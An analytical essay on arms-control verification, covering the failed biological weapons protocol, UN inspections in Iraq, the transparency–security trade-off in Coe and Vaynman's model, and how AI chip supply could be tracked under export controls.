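In 1991 the members asked a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to study possible verification measures. The experts had to consider what each measure would cost, how well it could distinguish banned work from permitted work, and how it might affect commercial secrets. In 1994 a special conference told a new body, the Ad Hoc Group, to draft a binding agreement. By early 2001 the draft ran to 343 pages, with brackets around the disputed wording. The group's chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, replaced it with a 218-page compromise.

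*The Composite Protocol Text* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2001) goes through the compromise article by article. Each member would first declare any offensive programme it had run between 1946 and joining the convention, and any defensive programme from the past ten years. It would then report each year on its biodefence work, its highest-security laboratories, certain vaccine plants and other sites that handled listed agents in specified ways.

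Inspectors could make up to 120 visits a year worldwide. Between 60 and 90 of these would be to declared sites chosen at random, and the rest would be to help governments with their declarations or to clear up puzzling ones. No country would receive more than seven random visits a year, and every country with declared sites would receive at least two in five years. The host would decide how much of a site the inspectors saw on a random visit.

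The draft also allowed investigations, subject to a vote by a council of member states. If a country reported a biological attack on its own territory, an investigation would go ahead unless three-quarters of those voting objected. Investigating a suspect factory, or a suspicious outbreak of disease in another country, would need a majority in favour. The country under investigation would have to make every reasonable effort to show that it was complying, but would have the final say over access.

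### The American reasons

When Donald Mahley, the chief American negotiator, spoke in Geneva on 25 July, over 50 of the roughly 55 participating countries had endorsed Tóth's text as the basis for a final agreement. Mahley said the United States could not support the draft "even with changes" (*Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*, 2001). Rissanen (2001), in *United States Rejects Protocol*, called this a double rejection because Washington refused both the draft and further negotiation.

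Mahley's first reason was that the protocol would do little to expose cheating. A brewery, a vaccine factory and a weapons plant can all grow microbes in the same kind of tank. A weapons maker can start from a tiny sample, so it doesn't need a large stockpile, and it can sterilise the equipment before a visit. Chemical weapons are somewhat easier to look for. As Mahley pointed out, their ingredients are toxic and corrosive, so the plants that make them have recognisable features, and economics keeps the number of plants small. He estimated that thousands, if not tens of thousands, of American sites were relevant to the biological convention, and said the list changed frequently.

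The draft covered only a small share of relevant sites, and inspectors would visit only a small share of those. If the United States had 5,000 relevant sites and declared 50 of them, seven random visits a year would give each declared site about a 14% chance of a visit and the other 4,950 no chance. A government that wanted to cheat would use an undeclared site. Most visits would also go to countries with large biotechnology industries, which Mahley considered the least likely to be seeking weapons. Krass had made the same complaint about nuclear inspections in Germany, Japan and Canada.

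Mahley thought more intrusive inspections would not have helped. American officials had examined the most extensive inspections physically possible and concluded that even these would not produce useful, accurate or complete information. If they were right, the protocol failed the marginal test at any level of access, because wider access would expose more secrets without reducing the risk.

Mahley's other main concern was that visits could expose secrets. The United States had the most extensive biodefence programme of any country in the talks, and details of that work could show an enemy which germs the country was unprepared for. Companies had secrets that were hard to protect because they looked ordinary. A plant's total capacity can reveal the size of a firm's market, and the layout of its equipment can reveal why it produces more cheaply than its rivals. Firms could cover things up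 during a visit, but Mahley feared that competitors or hostile governments would then cite this as a sign of guilt.

### What the supporters answered

Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, replied to the statement almost line by line. They wrote that the drafters had only ever meant to list the most relevant sites. Government surveys suggested that this was manageable. Canada expected to declare 30 to 50 sites, Italy 40, and the five Nordic countries 50 between them. The United States had itself successfully pressed for the draft to cover fewer biodefence and production sites, so it was partly responsible for the gaps it complained about. These points are fair and show that the system would have been affordable and orderly, but they do not explain how it would have found a weapons programme at an undeclared site.

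The three also accused Washington of failing to compare the protocol with the convention alone, under which declarations are voluntary and patchy and there are no visits. That is the right comparison for the marginal test, but Mahley had made it when he said that the protocol would not improve the American ability to verify compliance. The two sides disagreed about the size of the improvement, and neither had measured it. Pearson and colleagues rated random visits "good" at deterring violations and investigations "high", but these ratings were their own judgments.

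Their best argument is that routine declarations and visits could prevent misperceptions between countries with nothing to hide, even if no violator was ever caught. Without such openness, governments have to rely on press reports and intelligence estimates, which tend to reflect worst-case assumptions. They cite historical research that found such misperceptions had led countries to start offensive biological programmes before 1945. Mahley's only answer was that the protocol would not increase American confidence in compliance.

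The fear that random visits would expose secrets looks overstated, because the host would control inspectors' access. But that control also supports Mahley's first objection, since inspectors who see only what the host chooses to show them will find few weapons. The visits would probably have done little harm, and little good beyond calming mistaken fears.

The case for investigations is much stronger. Mahley said the ability to examine disease outbreaks was important for any protocol, and he objected to other delegations' attempts to restrict it. His arguments about random samples of harmless factories have little bearing on an investigation that starts from a suspicious outbreak. A less burdensome protocol could have kept the investigations and dropped most of the visits, but he said no modification would allow the draft to achieve its objectives.

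Other countries might have refused such a protocol, or even the draft being negotiated. Some delegations wanted to end existing export controls in return for accepting inspections, and the United States was not going to agree to that. The talks could well have failed even if Mahley had not given his speech.

In November 2001, a few weeks after letters containing anthrax had killed four people in the United States, Under Secretary of State John Bolton raised another objection. He told the convention's review conference that the protocol would have given cheats a "safe harbor" while lulling everyone else into "a false sense of security". Pearson, Dando and Sims (2002), in *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference*, replied that a country with a secret programme would be unlikely to join, because the protocol would make exposure more likely. This answers Bolton fairly well, since nobody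 would feel reassured about a country that had stayed out. But it also concedes much of Mahley's argument, because inspectors would then have spent their time visiting honest countries.

President Bush proposed alternatives that month, including national criminal laws against biological weapons work and a United Nations procedure for investigating suspicious outbreaks. The UN procedure was similar to the strongest part of the rejected protocol.

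### Why money did not decide it

Krass had expected worldwide monitoring of a biological ban to be extremely expensive. In *The Emerging Protocol*, Pearson (1999) estimated that the new organisation would need about 200 staff and $30 million a year, roughly half the budget of the organisation that inspects chemical plants. He went through that organisation's posts one by one, removed those with no biological equivalent and scaled down the rest, assuming about 100 visits and investigations a year.

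The two views are compatible, because $30 million would have paid for visits to a small sample of sites. In 2000 the chemical inspectors planned 132 industry visits for 8.84 million Dutch guilders, or about €30,000 each. At that price, visiting 10,000 biological sites once a year would cost €300 million, if anyone could find enough qualified inspectors.

A quarter share of the scheme on offer would have cost the United States $7.5 million a year. Assuming a biological attack would do $100 billion of harm, that expense would be justified if the scheme cut the yearly chance of an attack by at least 0.0075 percentage points. Mahley did not mention the draft's price. The American decision depended on whether the protocol would reduce the risk at all, and on how much the secrets were worth.

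The second of these varied by country. A government with a small biodefence programme had little to expose, so it could reasonably support a protocol that the United States had some reason to refuse. The European Union, which spoke for 27 countries including its associates, said in November that it deeply regretted the failure to reach an agreement.

### A theory of which technologies can be inspected

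Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that nearly all technology is dual-use to some degree, so the label alone predicts little. They explain cases like this one by how a technology scores on two scales.

Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses of a technology. It depends on what the equipment looks like, whether the two uses require different development work, how states deploy it and how fast they can convert it. When the uses are hard to tell apart, a treaty needs more intrusive monitoring. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When it is widely used, an inspector checking one weapon can learn a great deal about other things, so governments are less willing to let inspectors in.

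| | Few uses | Uses throughout the economy and armed forces |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Best prospects for agreement, as with long-range missiles since 1970 | Agreements with limited inspections or none, as with warships and aircraft |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Agreements with intrusive inspections, as with nuclear technology | A "dead zone", as with drones, cyber weapons and biotechnology since 1953 |

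To test this, Vaynman and Volpe listed 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves and rated each one high or low on both scales. Some ratings changed over time, so they counted 29 episodes in all. For each episode, they looked at which agreements governments reached, what monitoring the agreements included, and what negotiators said at the time about information problems. Only one of the five episodes in the dead zone produced an arms control agreement, the 1972 ban on biological weapons.

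Their most convincing evidence comes from negotiations over space weapons. In 1967 the superpowers agreed not to put nuclear weapons in orbit. The treaty had no verification provisions, and American officials thought their own intelligence could tell a Soviet weapon from a scientific satellite. During the 1970s satellites and spacecraft took on many more military and civilian tasks, and a craft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989. In the first round, the Soviet Union wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, and the United States could not find a way to prove that the shuttle was harmless. Yet the two governments signed a treaty limiting long-range missiles in June 1979, while those talks were making no progress, so bad relations alone cannot explain why the anti-satellite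 talks failed.

The test is limited because Vaynman and Volpe assigned the ratings themselves and used only five episodes, one of which concerns motor vehicles. Their treatment of biology is also open to question. They describe both chemical and biological weapons as confined to specialised military units, and both civilian industries as widespread, but they place chemical technology among those with few uses and modern biotechnology in the dead zone. Mahley's explanation of the difference seems better because it rests on distinguishability: an inspector can recognise some chemical plants by their features, but most biological plants have no such features.

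The biological convention fits poorly with a theory that predicts no agreement. Vaynman and Volpe count it as support, arguing that its verification problems made it a flawed institution. Their theory is better seen as explaining why the convention has no inspectors. States signed it anyway, so they may agree to ban a technology even if nobody can inspect it.

They expect artificial intelligence to fall in the dead zone too, because a system's purpose is hidden in its code and so many other products and weapons will contain AI. For such technologies, they suggest regulating behaviour instead of possession, because outsiders can observe the effects of behaviour. The Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, already works this way. However, under this approach outsiders discover violations only after the damage has occurred.

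### What the ban was worth without verification

The Soviet Union was one of the convention's three depositary states, which look after the treaty, but it violated the ban almost from the start. In the 1970s it built up a weapons programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that also did legitimate pharmaceutical work. Tens of thousands of people worked on the programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the government blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected the truth within a year but learned the scale of the programme only after a senior Biopreparat scientist defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

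The ban therefore failed to restrain the Soviet Union, the rival that mattered most to the United States. Joining was still not an obviously bad bargain. President Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969, before the treaty existed, so the United States had nothing more to give up, and there were no inspections to pay for. The Soviet Union had a biological weapons programme before 1972 and would very likely have kept one without the treaty. The main harm was whatever false confidence the treaty created while American officials underestimated the Soviet programme.

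The benefits are harder to establish. Most members have never had a known biological weapons programme, but most would probably not have wanted one anyway, so the convention accounts for only some of that restraint. It did force the Soviet Union to hide its work, which made open testing and training impossible. It also meant that Yeltsin could end the programme by returning to an existing promise instead of negotiating a new one. For a treaty with almost no running costs, these modest benefits are enough to pass the total test, provided that governments keep up their defences and do not treat a promise as evidence of compliance.

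The Soviet case also suggests what the protocol might have achieved. Random visits to Biopreparat's declared sites would probably have found clean tanks and plausible vaccine research. An investigation at Sverdlovsk could have revealed more, even if the Soviet authorities had kept inspectors out of the plant. When outside scientists were able to study the outbreak in 1992, they found that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant, a pattern that contaminated meat could not explain.

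Visits could work too if the visitors knew what to look for. In January 1991, British and American experts who had the defector's information toured four Soviet laboratories and left convinced that the programme was offensive, despite their hosts' denials. That counts against Mahley's claim that even the most intrusive inspections would not yield useful information. It offers little support for random visits, because the experts had chosen their sites using intelligence.

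### The talks since 2022

For two decades after the American refusal, the convention's members discussed national laws, laboratory safety and disease surveillance but did not negotiate on verification. In December 2022 they set up a working group to strengthen the convention, including its compliance and verification measures, and hoped it would finish by the end of 2025. The group works by consensus, so a single country can block a result. In December 2024 it failed to agree even on two less contentious proposals, one for a body to review scientific developments and one for a body to promote international cooperation.

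In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system. He did not explain what data the system would use or who would have to supply them, the questions on which the protocol had failed. As of 2026, the convention still has no inspectors or binding declarations.

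## Iraq and the security cost of being inspected

American officials rejected the biological weapons protocol partly because inspectors might learn too much about their country's defences. Saddam Hussein, who ruled Iraq from 1979 to 2003, worried about his own safety, because United Nations inspectors wanted to search his palaces and question the men who guarded him. He thought the risk too great to accept the inspections in full, so Iraq obstructed them, and American officials took this as a sign that it was hiding weapons. In 2003 the United States invaded, at far greater cost than the inspections, and then learned that the weapons programmes had ended years earlier.

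Coe and Vaynman (2019) built a theory around this kind of cost in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. Weapons are expensive, so two rivals should both prefer a deal that gives each side what it could get by arming, without the expense. Coe and Vaynman think the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, only partly explains why such deals are rare, because a government can prove its honesty by letting inspectors go wherever they like. They try to explain why governments rarely allow such inspections.

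### How inspections can rule out a deal

The model has two states, A, which does the monitoring, and B, which might arm. In each round, they bargain over a good worth 1. A either attacks or offers B a share, which B can accept or refuse. B also decides whether to admit inspectors and whether to spend k on arming. Arming succeeds with probability λ, and if it does, B can demand a larger share from then on. "Attacking" stands for any costly response by A, including sanctions or a military build-up of its own.

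If B tries to arm and fails, A detects the attempt with probability τ. Inspectors raise τ, but they may also show A where B is weak, which improves A's prospects in a conflict. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off.

It puts two limits on any deal. Monitoring must be good enough to deter B from arming in secret, which sets a minimum for τ. The minimum is higher if B could arm quickly or if success would greatly change the balance of power. If satellites and spies already reach it, the two states can do without inspectors. Otherwise B has to open up, but only as far as A would still rather keep the deal than attack with what it has learned. That sets a maximum, the highest τ for which

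1 + δW(τ) − k + δ[λN + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

Here δ is the weight the states give to the next round compared with this one, so the right-hand side is the value of peace over all rounds. W(τ) is what A can expect from a conflict, given what inspectors have seen. N is what B can expect from a conflict once armed, and V is what B can expect without a deal if the attempt to arm fails. The left-hand side adds up the current round, A's temptation to attack, and B's temptation to expel the inspectors and arm. If this total exceeds the value of peace, no division will keep both sides in the deal. When A needs inspectors, a deal exists only if the minimum τ is no higher than the maximum.

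A simplified, one-round example shows how the limits can conflict. Suppose peace is worth 100 to the two sides together. B could expect 40 from expelling the inspectors and arming openly, so it needs at least 40 from the deal, which leaves A with at most 60. Arming secretly would bring B 70 if A missed it and 20 if A caught it. If τ is the chance that A catches it, B can expect 70 − 50τ from secret arming. A deal that gives B 40 therefore keeps it honest only if monitoring catches at least 60% of attempts. Without inspections, A would get 50 from attacking, and it would get more as inspectors see more.

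| | A's payoff from attacking | Detection A needs | Detection B can safely allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections reveal little else | 50 + 10τ | At least 60% | Up to 100% |
| Inspections reveal many weaknesses | 50 + 25τ | At least 60% | Up to 40% |

A deal is possible in the first case but not in the second. Giving B a larger share does not help. With 45, B would stay honest at 50% detection, but A, left with only 55, would attack if detection were above 20%.

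Coe and Vaynman assume that inspections cost no money. They accept that a high enough cost could prevent a deal but suspect this is rare. In the second case, a bigger inspection budget would make things worse, because better inspections would also improve A's chances of winning a war. Under the total test, the agreement would be worthwhile for A but too dangerous for B.

The model also suggests that refusing inspections is weak evidence that a state is hiding weapons. Coe and Vaynman explain in an appendix that a state without a deal keeps monitors out to protect its position in a conflict, not to hide its arming, which the other side expects anyway.

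### What safeguards missed and inspectors found

Routine IAEA safeguards missed Iraq's nuclear programme, and Mohamed ElBaradei, who later headed the agency, compared it to "a beat cop with a blindfold". The programme grew mainly after June 1981, when Israel bombed a French-built reactor complex near Baghdad that was under IAEA safeguards. According to the book chapter *Sanctions with Inspectors*, Saddam responded by putting more money into the programme and hiding it. His scientists first separated uranium isotopes in January 1986. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq began a crash effort to build a bomb within six months. American bombing in the 1991 Gulf War wrecked much of the programme, but the United States discovered its full extent only afterwards.

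The ceasefire terms in Security Council Resolution 687 banned Iraq from having nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. A new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), checked everything except the nuclear programme, which an IAEA team checked. The resolution put the burden of proof on Iraq and linked the lifting of economic sanctions to its disarmament, as the Arms Control Association explains.

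Saddam chose to declare only what foreigners already knew about. In 1991 his government secretly destroyed most of the undeclared weapons, along with records that could have proved their destruction. Inspectors found enough evidence to make Iraq admit that it had planned a uranium enrichment plant at Al-Furat and worked on bomb design at Al-Atheer. Saddam agreed to the destruction of eight buildings at Al-Atheer. By 1993 the head of Iraq's centrifuge research thought the inspectors had removed the country's machinery for making nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's director later credited UNSCOM and the IAEA with removing most of Iraq's prohibited capabilities even though Iraq did not fully cooperate (Arms Control Association, *Disarming Iraq*).

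The biological programme stayed hidden for longer. Iraq admitted the programme's existence in July 1995 but denied putting germs into weapons. The next month Hussein Kamil, Saddam's son-in-law and a senior figure in the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan and told inspectors about biological warheads. Iraqi officials then packed documents, microfiches and centrifuge parts into boxes, locked them in a henhouse on Kamil's farm and hinted that inspectors should look there.

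The CIA concluded in 2004 that this had been a genuine attempt to come clean. At the time, it increased suspicion because it showed how much Iraq had managed to hide. American intelligence agencies came to treat the lack of evidence for weapons programmes as what they would expect from a skilled deceiver. A US investigation after the invasion found that Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but intended to resume them once sanctions ended.

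### Palaces, bodyguards and spies

After Kamil's defection, UNSCOM began to investigate how Iraq had concealed its weapons. The investigation led to the Special Security Organization, which hid weapons work and also protected Saddam. Inspectors also needed to see his palaces, which were large and numerous enough to hide weapons. But a visit might reveal where he slept and how his guards worked.

Saddam had good reason to worry, because the United States was encouraging coups against him in a covert campaign that had reportedly cost the CIA $100 million by 1996. According to Coe and Vaynman, the CIA infiltrated inspection teams and reportedly used visits to coordinate with plotters. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to the palaces, the security organisation or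 similar sites. Some American analysts suspected that Iraq was trying to protect Saddam's security, but senior officials generally took the obstruction as proof of hidden weapons.

Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral inspectorate could ease the trade-off by reporting only whether a state complies. Egel and Vaynman (2021) point out in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* that both sides must trust such a body to keep their secrets as well as to detect violations. UNSCOM was supposed to be neutral, but the United States used it for espionage. This produced some intelligence on Saddam but made it more dangerous for him to accept the inspections the United States was demanding.

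Iraq stopped cooperating with inspectors in August 1998, and they were absent for four years after American and British air strikes that December. Saddam let them return in November 2002 under threat of invasion, and they were still working there days before the war began in March 2003.

The war exposes a gap in the model, in which A can miss real arming but never raises a false alarm. Coe and Vaynman say that a modest rate of false alarms would not change their results much, but a high rate would make deals harder to sustain. Iraq was a false alarm, and wrongly concluding that a rival is cheating can do even more harm than wrongly trusting it.

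### Whether the trade-off caused the failure

The main rival explanation is that Saddam did not believe sanctions would ever end, whatever he revealed. *Sanctions with Inspectors* supports this with recordings from the same archive. In August 1991 Saddam complained to his advisers that he had given up his missiles and weapons and received "not even a piece of bread" in return. He later described his choice as sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them. American officials gave him grounds for this view. In March 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected the idea that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations, and in October 1998 Congress made it American policy to seek his removal.

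Each explanation fits a different period. Before 1995, Iraq concealed many things that had little to do with Saddam's safety. For example, it stripped a centrifuge laboratory to the studs and dug up the topsoil to remove traces of uranium. Saddam's fear that each admission would bring more punishment explains this much better than a fear of assassins. That fear also explains why Iraq revealed so much after Kamil defected, since the inspectors were going to find out anyway. The disputes over palaces and bodyguards came mostly after 1995, and Coe and Vaynman's explanation is stronger there. But they go too far in claiming that Iraq would have accepted any inspection, however thorough, if it had posed no danger to the regime.

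Both problems arose because the American government wanted Saddam gone, which made it unlikely to lift sanctions or to ignore useful intelligence about his guards. But they call for different remedies. Better protection of secrets might have persuaded him to open the palaces without convincing him that sanctions would end. A firm schedule for lifting sanctions would have rewarded him for cooperating but left him exposed to a coup.

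Iraqi domestic politics also contributed. According to Braut-Hegghammer's *Cheater's Dilemma* (2020), Iraq's leaders expected sanctions to continue whether they confessed or kept denying, and they struggled to control their own officials. Some officials feared that even an authorised disclosure would anger Saddam. Neither Coe and Vaynman nor *Sanctions with Inspectors* finds evidence in the Iraqi records for an older theory that he wanted Iran to think he still had weapons.

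Better inspections could have prevented the war only if weapons were the American reason for it. A post on Duck of Minerva, a political science blog, argues that Washington invaded mainly to stop a suspected nuclear programme. Stieb's *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023) calls this view the security school and contrasts it with a hegemony school, which holds that the purpose was to preserve and extend American dominance. MERIP's *A Case for Concern Not a Case for War* (January 2003) blamed the crisis on the American policy of regime change and argued that inspections had already contained Iraq.

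The inspections of 2002 and 2003 give the hegemony school some support, since Iraq had admitted inspectors and the United States invaded anyway. But they do not settle the matter, because less than four months of visits would not have reassured American officials who expected Iraq to hide its weapons well, and Iraq had agreed to the visits only as an army gathered on its border.

### Comparing the bill for inspections with the bill for war

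Coe and Vaynman argue that permanent inspectors at every suspect site would have satisfied Washington at a small fraction of the war's cost. They cite a 2008 book by Joseph Stiglitz and Linda Bilmes that puts the war's cost to the United States at $3 trillion. This estimate is on the high side because it includes wider economic losses as well as military spending. Coe and Vaynman point to the American teams that searched Iraq after the invasion as evidence that thorough inspections would have been cheap. That comparison is misleading because those teams worked in a country that an army had already occupied at enormous expense.

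Their conclusion holds even under a much less favourable assumption. If permanent inspections had cost $1 billion a year, more than three times what the IAEA now spends on nuclear verification worldwide and the OPCW spends on everything combined, fifty years of them would have cost $50 billion. That is 1.7% of the war's estimated $3 trillion cost, so on money alone, inspections would have been worth paying for if they lowered the chance of war by about two percentage points. If the war cost $1 trillion, they would have had to lower it by five points. Even someone who thinks the hegemony school is probably right could accept that inspections might have lowered the chance by that much.

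Sanctions cost Iraq much more than inspections did, and ordinary Iraqis suffered most of the harm. Before the war over Kuwait, Iraq imported 70% of its food, medicine and agricultural chemicals. In 1995 the Security Council offered to let it raise up to $1 billion every 90 days for food and medicine, and Saddam at first refused even that. The total loss is hard to estimate. *Sanctions with Inspectors* gives figures that show national output falling from $180 billion in 1990 to less than $0.5 billion in 1991, but such an extreme drop probably reflects the exchange rate more than production. Full inspections would have left most Iraqis better off, but they needed the approval of Saddam, who faced most of the danger from inspections and was largely spared the hunger that sanctions caused.

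An American promise to leave Saddam Hussein in power and lift sanctions if he complied was more likely to change his mind than any other concession, and more money for inspectors would not have changed it. Washington was unwilling to make that promise, and he would have had little reason to believe it. Giving up the hope of removing a brutal dictator would have been a real sacrifice for the United States, and the comparison should include it along with the inspectors' salaries.

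Before the invasion, the Arms Control Association proposed a compromise short of war, with renewed inspections and tighter monitoring of Iraq's borders, but admitted that this might provide less certainty than occupying Baghdad. Critics thought weak inspections would be worse than none. The Heritage Foundation complained in *Disarming Iraq* that Iraq had already negotiated restrictions that weakened the original system, and the Washington Institute warned of a false sense of security like the one IAEA visits had created before 1990. These fears were reasonable in 2002, but restrictions on searching sensitive sites were also a way to look for a level of access both sides could accept, and a small remaining risk of hidden weapons was easier to contain in a country under sanctions and close surveillance.

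### The same problem between great powers

Coe and Vaynman find the trade-off in two other periods. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships but failed to limit armies and air forces. Battleships took years to build in open shipyards, so spies and newspapers could track them. Checking armies and aircraft would have required inspectors, and in 1932 the British Admiralty warned that they might discover how little war material Britain had left. Ministers worried most about France, a friendly country that might then stop relying on Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. American officials feared that Japan would learn about the defences of the Philippines.

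During the Cold War, talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but similar talks succeeded in 1972, after satellites had made it possible to count missile silos from space. The INF Treaty still needed inspectors. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections at any time and place, but dropped the idea when its officials considered what Soviet inspectors might see in American factories. Negotiators later settled for narrower access, including a sensor at the Soviet factory gate that could identify a banned missile without revealing the details of a permitted one. Soviet leaders also decided that their generals' secrecy was mostly hiding waste and incompetence.

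That last change makes the theory harder to test. Egel and Vaynman accept that leaders can change their minds about how much secrecy they need. If the danger from inspections is whatever leaders believe it is, a historian may be tempted to call it severe whenever talks fail and mild whenever they succeed. Gorbachev's wish for better relations with the West could explain both the new view of secrecy and the treaty. Coe and Vaynman's evidence is strongest where officials described the danger before they knew how the talks would end, as the Admiralty did, or as the CIA did in a 1951 report on how much Soviet inspectors might learn in the United States.

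They also note that the arms races they studied account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. The cases are therefore important, but the trade-off may not have caused all of that spending, because some of those rivals might have armed even if inspections had been perfectly safe.

### Better sensors and better spies

Vaynman (2021) argues in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* that a more powerful sensor can make a treaty less likely. She asks how a new technology affects monitoring from outside a country, whether its users can prove what it does and doesn't collect, and whether it makes things easier to hide. Small satellites do well by these criteria. They can photograph a base whether or not its owner consents, so using the pictures to verify a treaty exposes nothing new.

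Drones are useful for spying from outside a country but less promising for treaty inspections. A drone can leave its agreed route, and proving that its software would prevent this might itself reveal military secrets. Vaynman sees a similar problem with artificial intelligence. AI can search satellite images faster than people can, but a government that lets in inspectors equipped with it cannot know what the software might infer from data that looks harmless. Her doubts about the reliability of AI are now dated, but this objection becomes stronger as the software improves. The same objection would apply to the AI system President Trump proposed for verifying the biological weapons ban, if that system relied on data from inside other countries.

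She therefore expects cameras and human inspectors to remain common, because governments understand what each can see, though nobody can check what an inspector remembers. Her most practical suggestion is for rivals to develop monitoring tools together, so that neither has to trust a device the other built.

Recent work on verifying nuclear warheads tries to limit what inspectors learn. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) notes that American and Russian treaties focused on dismantling missiles and bombers, partly because checking warheads directly could reveal their design. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) proposes a digital "passport" that would let a country prove facts about each warhead while keeping other details secret. Such methods could let a state safely accept more monitoring. They work best when the secret is inside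 an object the state has already agreed to present. They would have helped much less in Iraq, where inspectors were looking for undeclared weapons and the secret was the layout of the building they had to search.

Researchers disagree about what the theory implies for AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) supports arms control for military AI but concedes that getting every advanced country to open up its systems currently looks impossible. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) agrees that controls on AI in general are unlikely to succeed. It makes an exception for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and argues that states could agree to control its development even if the balance between transparency and security was poor. Coe and Vaynman's model allows for this if both governments believe that winning the race would be disastrous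 for the winner too. B would then gain little from cheating, which would lower the minimum level of monitoring, and A would gain little from exploiting what its inspectors saw, which would raise the maximum. This argument fails if either government expects to win safely.

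## Tracking the supply of AI chips

Vaynman and Volpe expect artificial intelligence to be hard to cover with an agreement, mainly because inspectors cannot easily tell what a piece of software is for. The hardware is easier to track. Large AI systems depend on AI chips, processors built for training and running AI models, and most proposals for AI agreements begin by establishing who has them. No such agreement exists yet, but the United States has restricted sales of its best chips to China since 2022, so there is some evidence of what it costs to control them and how often they reach buyers who are barred from having them.

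### Why chips are the thing to count

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes computing power as detectable, excludable and quantifiable. It is detectable because training a large model takes buildings and a lot of electricity, excludable because a seller can refuse to supply the chips, and quantifiable because engineers can count the operations the chips perform. A finished model has none of these advantages, because anyone who has it can copy it for almost nothing. A smuggler who wants a thousand more chips has to buy and move every one of them, and they are expensive. Chinese research institutions recently paid about $30,000 per chip for 56 restricted chips, based on figures in Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*.

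Very few companies can make AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that the Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that AI chips need. Three firms make the high-speed memory, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. A tracking system could therefore start at a handful of factories, whereas Mahley thought thousands of sites were relevant to the biological convention.

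Chips are also easier to audit than plutonium powder, because each one is a separate object that can be individually identified. If a company bought 10,000 chips, resold 500 and scrapped 100, an inspector should find 9,400. Any gap means chips are missing or the records are wrong. Inspectors need a different kind of monitoring to learn what the chips are computing.

### What export controls cost in the 1990s

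Export licences are the oldest way to control where sensitive goods go, and the American system of the 1990s gives an idea of what they cost. Krass guessed that the government spent $100 to $1,000 on each of 75,000 applications a year, or $7.5 million to $75 million in total, and he settled on a few tens of millions. Only about one application in a hundred posed a real threat and needed to be denied, so each denial cost $10,000 to $100,000 of public money, or roughly twice that at today's prices.

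Krass did not find this unreasonable, provided the denials stopped sales that would have done real harm. Still, cost per denial is an awkward measure, because one denied application might have covered a single machine tool or a roomful of computers, and the buyer could try another supplier. It also leaves out sales that exporters never proposed because they expected a refusal.

Export controls cost industry far more than they cost the government. A survey of 42 large exporters found that they spent an average of $1.3 million each on licensing and compliance in 1992, or about $55 million in total. (Krass gives the total as nearly $30 million, which appears to be a mistake.) Krass estimated that controls on weapons-related technology led to $1–10 billion a year in lost sales, at least 13 times what the government spent.

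Sales lost to the chip ban are a cost of restraint rather than verification, though critics often count them as a cost of tracking.

Krass also argued that export controls work best when a product is scarce, hard to make and available from few suppliers, and when it has few uses apart from weapons. AI chips meet the first three conditions about as well as any product, but they fail the last because a weapons laboratory can use the same chip as a company that answers customers' emails.

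### Following a chip after it leaves the factory

Sales records are the cheapest source, because chipmakers and their customers keep them anyway. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI used public information to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million most capable AI chips to the companies that own them. Knowing who owns the chips does not establish where they are. In a separate effort aimed only at large, visible sites, Epoch identified the buildings that house about 15% of the chips. The first buyer may also be a shell company set up to resell the chips. A chip registry would address resale by requiring owners to report each transfer and location. Seven of the eight proposed AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include a registry. The expense would be mainly clerical and would fall on manufacturers and owners, but it would be hard to get a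 dishonest owner to report.

Export licensing records a declared user and lets the government refuse a sale. Taxpayers pay for the review, and exporters pay for the paperwork. According to Ansari, however, the American chip controls rest on the assumption that somebody can verify how buyers use chips after the sale and detect diversion through third countries, and the controls provide neither ability.

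Officials can fill part of that gap with end-use checks, which are visits to a buyer before or after shipment. In the 1990s the government made few of these checks and chose most at random. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security still has very few resources for them, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Sellers can also check on buyers, but only if the buyers cooperate. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the restricted chips, stopped selling to Megaspeed, a Singapore firm, after inspections of some shipments were blocked, its chief executive told the Senate in December 2026 (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026).

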